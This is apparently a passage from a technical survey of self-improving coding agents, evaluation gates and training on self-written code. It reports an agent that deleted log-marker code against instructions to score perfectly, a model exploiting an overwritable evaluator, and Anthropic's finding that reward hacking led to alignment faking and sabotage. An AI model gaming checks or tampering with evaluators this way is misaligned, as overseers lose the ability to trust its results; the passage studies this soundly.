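The parent formula can let a false acceptance spread through this archive, because it lowers an agent's weight for each child it has but doesn't limit the combined weight of the agent and its children. Suppose three agents without children have scores of 50%, 40% and 20%, and the first owes its score to an exploit. Their chances of selection are 61%, 33% and 6%. If the first agent then has four working children, its own weight drops to a fifth of what it was. But if the children inherit the exploit and also score 50%, the five agents together get 87% of the selections.

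### Which parts of the system matter

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. They also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller programming tasks in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before the search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always starts from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
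| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Starting from the best agent each time, which is close to keep-or-revert, scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench than the full system. Keeping only the latest working agent did far worse because one bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. Such edits are common. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the two weakest versions.

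When the first agent wrote every change, so that improved agents did not help produce their successors, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. This suggests that ordinary automated search produced nearly two thirds of the gain, and that self-improvement in the strict sense produced at most the other 11 points.

Even that estimate is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They also compared versions after the same number of rounds, not at the same cost. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of either of the two weakest versions cost about $10,000.

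The Polyglot result also shows how selection inflates a score. The best agent's 38.0% comes from 50 tasks that the loop used to guide the search. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, the best agent solved 30.7%, while the first agent's score barely changed (14.2%), so the gain was 16.5 points instead of 24.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported six passing tests it had never run.

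To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. The harness then searched the model's own text for those markers, since a model that wrote them itself was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks and scored between 0 and 2, where 2 meant that the harness found no imitation and the model had used tools throughout.

One agent reached 1.67 honestly, partly by removing invented tool results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0, the best score of the run, after only two changes to the original scaffold. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the harness found none, but the underlying fault remained.

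Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-editing. They report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough because the check relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. The harness would have to record tool use from outside the scaffold.

### Building on the best agent so far

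Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a system known as SICA that always builds on the best version so far. Earlier versions and their results stay on file for the agent to study, but only the leader writes the next change. The system ranks versions by a utility that combines accuracy, cost and speed:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

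Utility takes into account the cost and time of each task, up to $10 and 300 seconds, and is halved for a task that runs out of time. A gain of ten percentage points in accuracy raises utility as much as saving $2 or 60 seconds per task. A version that solves fewer tasks can therefore rank first because it is cheaper. That is reasonable if it is what the team wants, but it makes utility a poor measure of coding ability.

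SICA's score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 changes, at a cost of about $7,000. The last four versions scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. Each score has a standard error of about seven points, and 53% is the highest of 16 results, so it probably overstates that version's ability. The last seven versions averaged 45%, which is still a large improvement on the first.

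Part of the gain depends on the test conditions. Robeyns and colleagues limited each task to five minutes, which they note probably kept the first version's score low. Much of the early progress came from faster and cheaper file editing, which would matter less with a longer limit.

Early ideas also shaped later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, it tended to propose variations on it. The archive recorded the failures, but this didn't reliably lead the agent to a different idea.

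The agent could edit its entire codebase, which included the definitions of two of the benchmarks and the overseer, a second model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or off task. Robeyns and colleagues report no tampering with the overseer or those benchmarks.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high-scoring agent isn't always a good parent. It may have gained its last few points from advice that helps only on the benchmark, or its code may be so tangled that further edits tend to break it. A lower-scoring agent with a better editing tool may produce stronger children.

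According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next by the combined performance of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants average 38%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 47%. A rule based only on the agents' own scores would choose A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

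This helps if A was wrongly accepted because of a lucky score, since its descendants will tend to score lower and the family's average will fall. It doesn't help with an exploit that the descendants inherit, because their scores stay high and make the whole family look productive.

Darzi and colleagues report that the system reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It used a different model from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so the scores don't show which selection rule is better. In their own comparison, described earlier, their selection rule did only slightly better than using the parent's score alone.

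A later system, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), uses the archive to improve the edits. It compares how different agents attempted the same task and uses the differences to decide what a new agent should inherit. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite its procedure for proposing changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. A wrongly accepted change could then affect how the system looks for improvements as well as how it writes code.

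### Edits that come with a prediction

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", describes a system that checks individual edits instead of only comparing whole agents. The scaffold has seven types of component, such as tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps), each in its own files. It starts with a single tool, for running shell commands, so that any improvement must come from what the loop adds.

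Each round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts every benchmark task at least twice.
2. The loop compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits, and reverts edits that didn't work.
3. A second agent reads the logs and reports why tasks succeeded or failed.
4. A third agent edits the scaffold. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks the edit might break.

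The editing agent can't change the logs, the code that records them, the verifier or the model's settings, so it couldn't delete log markers the way the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

A bad edit is in use for at least one round before the loop can revert it, but the next edits then start from the corrected scaffold. If a round contains several edits and one fixes a task that another was supposed to fix, the check may attribute the fix to the wrong edit and keep it.

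The agent was better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, and the agent had predicted about half of the fixes that occurred. Both rates are roughly five times those of random guesses. But it predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that edits broke, so its own list of risks is a poor basis for choosing which regression tests to run.

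In ten rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The loop used all 89 tasks both to improve the scaffold and to score the result, and it kept the best version. The gain amounts to about six and a half more tasks solved, so picking the best version could account for a noticeable part of it.

Lin and colleagues also tested single components of the final scaffold in the initial one. Memory alone added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains total 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. On the 30 hard tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full scaffold 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several components making the agent repeat the same final checks. Edits that pass a gate separately can therefore reduce each other's gains, so the gate should also test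 them together.

### What the agent can change and what it can't

The main systems draw the line between fixed and editable parts in different places:

| System | Fixed | Editable | What decides which version continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Model weights, archive rule, choice of parent | The agent's code | Ability to edit code for entry to the archive; benchmark score and number of children for the choice of parent |
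| SICA | Model weights, rule for choosing the leader | The agent's whole codebase, including its overseer | Highest utility so far |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Model and its settings, verifier, logs | Seven types of scaffold component | Predictions checked in the next round; best benchmark score for the final version |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Model weights, evaluation signals, top-level control code | The scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | The model's own choice, based on scores it can't alter |

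Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement lets the model that writes the changes also choose which versions to keep. The model can select several different versions instead of only the highest scorer. This can preserve a promising idea with a low score, but it also lets a poor judgement outweigh the test results.

Self-Harness is another system in which an agent revises its own scaffold. Zhou describes it as searching for the agent's weaknesses and accepting changes based on regressions, which are tasks the agent used to complete but no longer can. This check addresses the damage that the predictions in Agentic Harness Engineering mostly missed, but it can protect only the abilities that the regression tests cover.

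Darzi and colleagues write that AIDE² keeps an agent's rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. That evaluation decides which rewrites AIDE² keeps, so it belongs to the steering set.

### Do the improvements carry over?

If a loop has made an agent better at programming, the new scaffold should also help on other tasks and with other models. Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested this by moving finished scaffolds to new settings without further changes:

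| Scaffold developed on | Tested on | Model in the test | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench (Darwin Gödel Machine) | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench (Darwin Gödel Machine) | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (Darwin Gödel Machine) | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
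| Polyglot (Darwin Gödel Machine) | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (Agentic Harness Engineering) | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (Agentic Harness Engineering) | Terminal-Bench 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |

The first row is the best evidence for a general improvement. On Polyglot, the scaffold developed on SWE-bench did almost as well as the one developed on Polyglot itself, which scored 30.7%. Better file editing is useful on both benchmarks.

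The scaffold developed on Polyglot transferred much less well. It gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the scaffold developed on SWE-bench, and only about one point on Polyglot with Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 32.0% of Polyglot with the initial scaffold, more than twice as many tasks as o3-mini. Much of the Polyglot improvement probably made up for difficulties that o3-mini had with the initial scaffold.

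The scaffold from Agentic Harness Engineering solved only about two more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks than its initial version. It had little room to improve, since the initial version already solved 75.2% and many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests. The improved scaffold also used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the initial version.

The scaffold also improved results with other models, so its benefits aren't limited to GPT-5.4. Lin and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign of general engineering experience. But the other models attempted the same 89 tasks on which the loop had developed the scaffold, and advice that fits those tasks would help any model that reads it. The gains may therefore be specific to Terminal-Bench.

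### Where the gains level off

A scaffold can only help a model use abilities it already has. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult science questions), it made little progress. The scaffold often just passed the question to o3-mini, which did better alone than the whole system did at the start. Some additions meant to encourage careful reasoning may have interrupted the model's own reasoning.

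Zhou found a similar limit in text-based games. Rewriting the scaffold raised the model's score by 39.3 points in BabyAI, a game about following instructions, but did not improve it in NetHack, which is much harder. On two easier puzzle sets, the evolved scaffolds scored 98% and 100% on tasks the loop had not used.

Starting from a weak scaffold also makes large gains easier. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise and SICA's 36-point rise were measured on subsets of SWE-bench Verified. In the same table, Live-SWE-agent rises from 70.6% to 75.4% on the full benchmark. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes this agent as extending its scaffold while it works on a task. The comparison is rough because the systems use different models and methods, but a team that already has a good agent can more realistically expect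 a gain of a few points.

Part of a measured gain may also come from spending more on each task. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first one. If an agent had a 20% chance of solving each task, making three independent attempts and always picking a correct one when it existed would raise its score to about 49% without any other improvement. In practice the effect is smaller, because the agent fails some tasks every time and sometimes picks the wrong attempt.

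Zhou cites a 2026 study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution*, which found that evolved scaffolds overfit severely and may do no better than giving the model more computation per task. Before promoting a new scaffold, a team should therefore give the old one the same computation budget, including repeated attempts, and run both on tasks from projects the loop has never used.

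## Feeding accepted code into model training

Unlike a new scaffold, training on accepted code changes the model's own abilities.

### Two ways to train on accepted code

In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on the programs that passed automated evaluation and leave out the rejected ones. This makes the model more likely to write programs similar to the accepted ones.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task several times, the harness scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

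advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose a model writes eight parsers and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing parser gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

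In both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, accepting incorrect code teaches the model to write more code like it. Rejecting correct code does more harm in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only misses a good example, but GRPO gives the correct program a negative advantage, which trains the model away from it.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* that the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 0 and 1 on a fixed batch of attempts, amounts to fine-tuning on the successes. On calculation tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 20.3% to 31.8%. Methods that generate new attempts throughout training reached 43.2% but were less stable. Without careful tuning, the success rate of one such method, GRPO, suddenly dropped to zero at the end of training.

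### What a gate does to the training data

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe the effect of a gate with one formula:

*q*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *c*) / *Z*(*x*)

- *x* is a task and *c* is a program written for it.
- *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the current model writes *c* when given *x*.
- *r*(*x*, *c*) is the probability that the gate accepts *c*. (Earlier sections used *r* for the false rejection rate.)
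- *Z*(*x*) is the share of the model's programs for *x* that the gate accepts, which is the sum of *p* × *r* over all programs. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one.
- *q*(*c* | *x*) is the share of *c* among the accepted programs for *x*, which become the training data.

The gate can only change the proportions of what the model already writes. If the model never produces a correct solution to a task, no gate can add one to the training data.

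Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and the other 50% fail. Then *Z* is 0.5, and the accepted programs are 80% correct and 20% wrong. If the next model reproduces this mixture exactly, all of its programs pass even though 20% are wrong, and further rounds with the same tests change nothing. The gate has doubled both the share of correct programs and the share of wrong programs that pass.

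The result is worse if the tests sometimes reject correct code, perhaps because they require a particular function name. Suppose that from the second round on, correct programs pass 90% of the time and the deceptive ones always pass. Each round then multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct programs by 1/0.9. The ratio starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and after ten more rounds it is 0.25/0.9¹⁰ = 0.72, so about 42% of the programs are wrong. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises from 92% to 94%.

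Wrong programs become more common whenever they pass more often than correct ones, even if the difference is small. Checkers can also reject correct answers much more often on some problems than on others. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), includes a model-based checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Filtering with such a checker would remove many of the most valuable examples from the training data.

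The example assumes that the next model copies its training data exactly. Real models generalise from their training data and can lose abilities that the data doesn't cover.

### Five rounds of training on self-written code

Song and colleagues trained four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on their own output. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps. They compared five rules:

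- **No gate:** accept everything.
- **Compile:** accept any program that Python can compile, which mainly checks its syntax.
- **Quality:** accept programs of at least 50 tokens without much repetition.
- **Perplexity:** from 20,000 programs, keep the quarter that the model itself finds most predictable.
- **Binary:** from 20,000 programs, keep the quarter for which the model most strongly favours the verdict "good" over "bad".

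The compile and quality gates are *external gates*, because their rules don't depend on the model that writes the programs. The perplexity and binary gates are *self-gates*, because they use that model's own judgement. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, the benchmark of short Python problems:

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
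| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Every model ended below its starting score under every rule. The same was true on MBPP+, a second set of basic Python problems, where the losses were often larger. Without a gate, SantaCoder dropped from 29.4% to 1.9%.

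The compile gate improved the property it checks. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the accepted programs counted as executable, compared with 33.4% without a gate. But the model's HumanEval+ score had fallen from 37.2% to 9.8%.

Song and colleagues' measure of "executable" code is generous because it counts programs that stopped only because a library was missing. In their breakdown of 500 programs from a run with the compile gate, 78.0% stopped for that reason after ten rounds, and only 11.4% ran without any error.

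### When a self-gate equals no gate

Song and colleagues also prove that a self-gate can have no effect. Suppose the gate accepts every program the model is likely to write for a task with the same probability *κ*. Then *Z* also equals *κ*, the two cancel in the formula, and *q* equals *p*. The accepted programs have the same mix of good and bad as the model's unfiltered output, so training on them is the same as training without a gate. This is true of a gate that accepts everything (*κ* = 1) and of one that accepts a random quarter of programs (*κ* = 0.25).

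They argue that self-gates tend towards this state because language models favour text in their own style. As training narrows the model's output, the range of text it favours narrows too, and it rates worse code more and more confidently.

The proof also applies to an external gate that stops distinguishing between programs. In the earlier example, every remaining program passed after the first round, so the tests had no further effect. But an external gate still enforces its original standard and would catch the old errors if they came back.

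A second result shows when a model can safely replace an external gate. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the two gates' acceptance probabilities for any program, and *z* the smallest share of the model's output that the external gate accepts for any task. The absolute differences between every program's shares of the two sets of training data then add up to at most 2*ε*/(*z* − *ε*). If *z* is 50% and *ε* is five percentage points, the limit is 0.22, so at most 11% of the training data would change.

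A team can compare the model's verdicts with test results on a sample in every round. The sample can show that the two gates increasingly disagree, but it can't establish *ε*, because the limit depends on the worst disagreement, not the average one.

### How well the results support external gates

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training on a model's own code requires external verification, but their results only partly support this. The binary self-gate gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 (17.2%) and Code Llama (21.4%) did best with no gate.

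Many of these differences are small. Qwen2.5-Coder solved four more of HumanEval+'s 164 problems with the binary gate than with the compile gate, and each figure comes from a single run. In another experiment, Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of the gate's decisions. The model kept 23.0% of its starting score on the original HumanEval with no reversals, 4.1% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 25.7% with 20% reversed. More errors shouldn't make a gate better, so chance variation between runs may be as large as the differences between gates.

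Much of the damage also came in the first round. Qwen2.5-Coder with the compile gate fell from 37.2% to 12.2% after one round, then stayed between 7.3% and 13.4%. According to the formula, training without a gate should change nothing, and removing programs that don't compile should only help. The loss therefore comes from something the formula leaves out. One plausible cause is that 3,000 training steps on only 5,000 programs from a narrow set of prompts damaged the model's other abilities. Training a model the same way on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the loss is unrelated to self-written code.

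The external gates were also very weak. Neither ran a functional test, so the file parser that splits quoted fields would have passed both. The main runs added no fresh human data, although earlier research reviewed by Song and colleagues found that a sufficient share of real data can stabilise this kind of training. In a side experiment with 5% fresh verified programs, the model kept 18.0% of its starting score, compared with 24.7% without them. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that adding fresh programs helps, though 5% may be too small a share.

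### Training on test results

Models that train on the results of functional tests often improve. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train the model Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems with three tests each. Its average test score on 90 other problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884, where 1 means passing every test.

This training differs from Song and colleagues' in several ways. The tests check what a program does, and the model also learns from its failures. People wrote the tasks and tests, so every step brings in information from outside the model. The models and training settings also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

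Plesner and colleagues also tested how random errors in the test results affected training. They selected groups of attempts with a set probability and reversed every result in those groups, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Up to a probability of 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct results. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point.

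The way GRPO works helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group reverses every advantage in that group. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its original size (80% minus 20%).

Errors in single attempts do more harm. Independently reversing the results of 10% of the attempts lowered Qwen3's best score from 0.900 to 0.864. This may be partly because a single error can strongly affect a group. If all eight attempts fail and the harness wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. With correct results, the model would have learned nothing from that group.

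*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the effect of random errors with a single number:

*J* = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted

The theory predicts that the gate's errors mainly slow learning if *J* is above zero. If *J* is zero, it predicts that the model learns nothing useful, and if *J* is below zero, that the model comes to produce mostly wrong programs. A gate that accepts 80% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5). In theory a model can still learn from this gate because training averages over many attempts, but the gate would be close to useless for approving a production release.

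A low *J* can still reduce the final result when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that in that study's programming experiments, training with correct rewards scored 20.8, while training with two gates that each had a *J* of 0.3 scored 14.6 and 16.0. The gate with more false acceptances produced the lower score.

Models also vary in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

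### Errors that recur every time

When a test suite misses a bug, repeated attempts don't average out the error. The faulty file parser passes its 40 tests every time, so each attempt reinforces the same mistake. Plesner and colleagues state that their random reversals don't represent errors of this kind.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in the reward for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", 0.6% of answers were correct after training, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Neither the overall error rate nor *J* reliably predicted these outcomes.

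Real gaps in test suites may do less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python problems. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 generated tests per problem. The versions were otherwise the same, and each ran five times for 400 steps.

The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better, and the gap is at most 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Even so, Zhang's audit of all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward but failed the stricter tests confirmed that almost half of the programs were wrong.

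The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. This resembles the worked example, in which the deceptive programs kept their share once everything passed. With the planted word "python", the model could learn one trick that worked on every task. Zhang's largest group of false acceptances, by contrast, contained 55 different wrong programs and showed no sign of deliberate exploitation.

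By that reasoning, the most dangerous weakness is one that a model can exploit across tasks, such as write access to the harness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up exploiting it in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the tasks.

Zhang's results cover only short problems and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models may find shortcuts that these models didn't, and longer programs have more places where faults can go unnoticed.

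### Finding errors before and during training

Zhang's study also includes a low-compute way to find weak tests before training. The untrained model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the team counts how many pass the original tests but fail the stricter ones. The problems with high counts were largely those that later produced false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A team could repair or remove these problems before training.

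Developers usually can't find such errors in the training log, because it records the same reward for a correct program and a wrong one that passes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what developers observe during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee a reduction without also losing correct answers. They propose checking some answers independently and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. For code, developers could run a sample of passing programs against tests that the reward doesn't use.

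If a team knows how often its tests are wrong, it can also correct the rewards for those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. One adjusts each reward so that it is right on average, which requires both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. The other reweights the training updates, needs only the false rejection rate, and was more stable when there were many errors. Both improved training, but corrections based on average rates are better suited to random errors than to a wrong program that passes every time.

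The error rates of a gate that uses a model need to be measured repeatedly because they change as the generator improves. One model-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

The choice of judge can also make a large difference. Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3's best score was 0.900 when the harness ran the tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

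### Filtering self-written tasks

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with reliable checks, and writing them by hand is expensive. In Zhou and colleagues' system, Self-Challenging Agents, the model writes its own tasks for using tools, such as changing an order in a shop's database. Each task has four parts:

1. an instruction
2. a verification function, which is code that decides whether an attempt succeeded
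3. an example solution
4. three failure cases, which are attempts that should not succeed

The system keeps a task only if the example solution passes the verification function and all three failure cases fail it. The first condition removes impossible tasks, and the second removes checks that are too lenient.

Both conditions are necessary. Requiring only that the verification function could run kept 47.7% of the generated tasks. Requiring a working solution reduced this to 9.5% but raised the share of false acceptances, because lenient functions are more likely to accept the example solution and so pass the filter. Some of the functions that remained passed an agent that did nothing. Adding the failure cases left 5.2% of the tasks, and a sample of 50 attempts then contained no false acceptances. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

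The filter applies the earlier idea of testing a harness on known-good and known-bad programs. If someone thought to include a known-bad file parser that splits quoted fields at line breaks, it would expose the gap in the 40 tests.

Many false rejections remained. A typical instruction for the agent to return "one of my latest orders" didn't specify which order, so a reasonable attempt could fail. The example solution can't reveal this problem, because the model that wrote it had already chosen a particular order.

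Training Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks raised its average success rate on four sets of existing test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model judged its own attempts, reached only 12.9%. That method also produced vaguer tasks, so the difference isn't due only to the judge.

In another comparison, a smaller model learned from all of a stronger model's attempts, successful or not, so the judge played no part. The new method then led by only 2.1 percentage points, instead of 10.6. This suggests that self-judging caused much of the earlier method's weakness, although a strong teacher may also make vague tasks less harmful.

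Self-Challenging Agents falls between an external gate and a self-gate. The model writes the verification functions, but they stay fixed once written and are tested against known successes and failures to check the model's judgement.

As a related safeguard against old bugs returning during training, Code-A1, described earlier, keeps a *Mistake Book* of tests that the code model has failed on each problem. Half of the code model's reward comes from these tests and half from new ones, so a program that passes the new tests but repeats an old mistake can't earn full reward. Wang and colleagues remove a test from the book once the model passes it. In a long training run, occasionally rerunning the removed tests would be safer.

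### When a model learns to cheat

The most serious evidence concerns what else a model learns when training rewards it for exploiting the test harness. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. One exploit ended the program early with a code that signalled success, so the harness did not detect the test failures.

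The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The training had not directly rewarded any of these other behaviours.

Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, probably because the model no longer associated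 cheating with being a harmful system.

The researchers chose exploitable tasks and taught the model about the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this result. It also concerns deliberate exploits. A parser that passes weak tests despite an accidental error may not have the same effect. Zhang's experiment involved errors of that kind but didn't test for misalignment.

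A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also found that misalignment rose when models began reward hacking, but not in models that never learned to. Inoculation prompts again reduced misalignment, almost to the level of models that had never reward hacked. Another experiment used synthetic documents to teach the model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model's answers reflected this even under adversarial questioning, but the training did not prevent the misalignment.

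Good test results after such treatment may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may behave well in standard tests but badly when a trigger appears. A team that has trained a model on exploitable tasks should therefore also test it in situations that resemble the training, such as coding tasks with weak tests, both with and without the inoculation prompt.

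## Releasing accepted code into production

Even if a team withdraws a bad program within minutes, customers may already have relied on its output, so careful teams release new code in small steps. AI systems now write much of this code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure covers all merged code, not only the output of promotion loops.

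### From merge request to rollback

Suppose the company with the file parser wants to release the version that finishes in 130 milliseconds. A careful release has six steps:

1. The loop opens a *merge request*, a proposal to add the new parser to the company's shared code. GitHub calls this a pull request.
2. A reviewer reads the change and approves or rejects it.
3. In a *shadow run*, the servers give each customer's file to both parsers. Customers get only the old parser's table, and a separate program compares the two tables.
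4. The new parser handles a small share of real traffic, such as 1%. Engineers call this a canary release.
5. If it does at least as well as the old parser, the company raises the share in stages to 100%.
6. From step 4 onwards, a script restores the old parser if the error rate or running time crosses a limit that the team chose in advance.

The shadow run is the step most likely to reveal this parser's fault. If one file in 500 has a line break inside quotation marks, 5,000 files will include about ten of them, and the two tables will differ each time. The canary release could easily miss the fault, because the new parser returns a wrong table without an error message, and a monitor that counts crashes would record those requests as successes.

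Shadow runs work best for programs that should give the same output as before. If a program recommends films, the old and new versions may reasonably recommend different ones, so a difference is weak evidence of a fault. A program that charges credit cards needs a simulated payment system during the shadow run, or it will charge customers twice.

The rollback script needs the same protection from the candidate code as the harness's clock. The script restores only the code, so any addresses that the faulty parser has already put in the wrong rows stay there.

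### How many clean requests are enough

If each request fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* requests in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance drops to 5% after about 30,000 requests, so a canary release needs about that many requests without a failure to exclude a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. This is the same 3/*n* rule that applied to testing the harness. If one request fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

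If a service gets a million requests a day and its canary receives 1% of them, the canary handles 30,000 requests in three days. Even then, the true failure rate could be just under the limit of one in 10,000, which would mean almost 100 failures a day after full release. The canary would have to run for 300 days to exclude a failure rate above one in a million.

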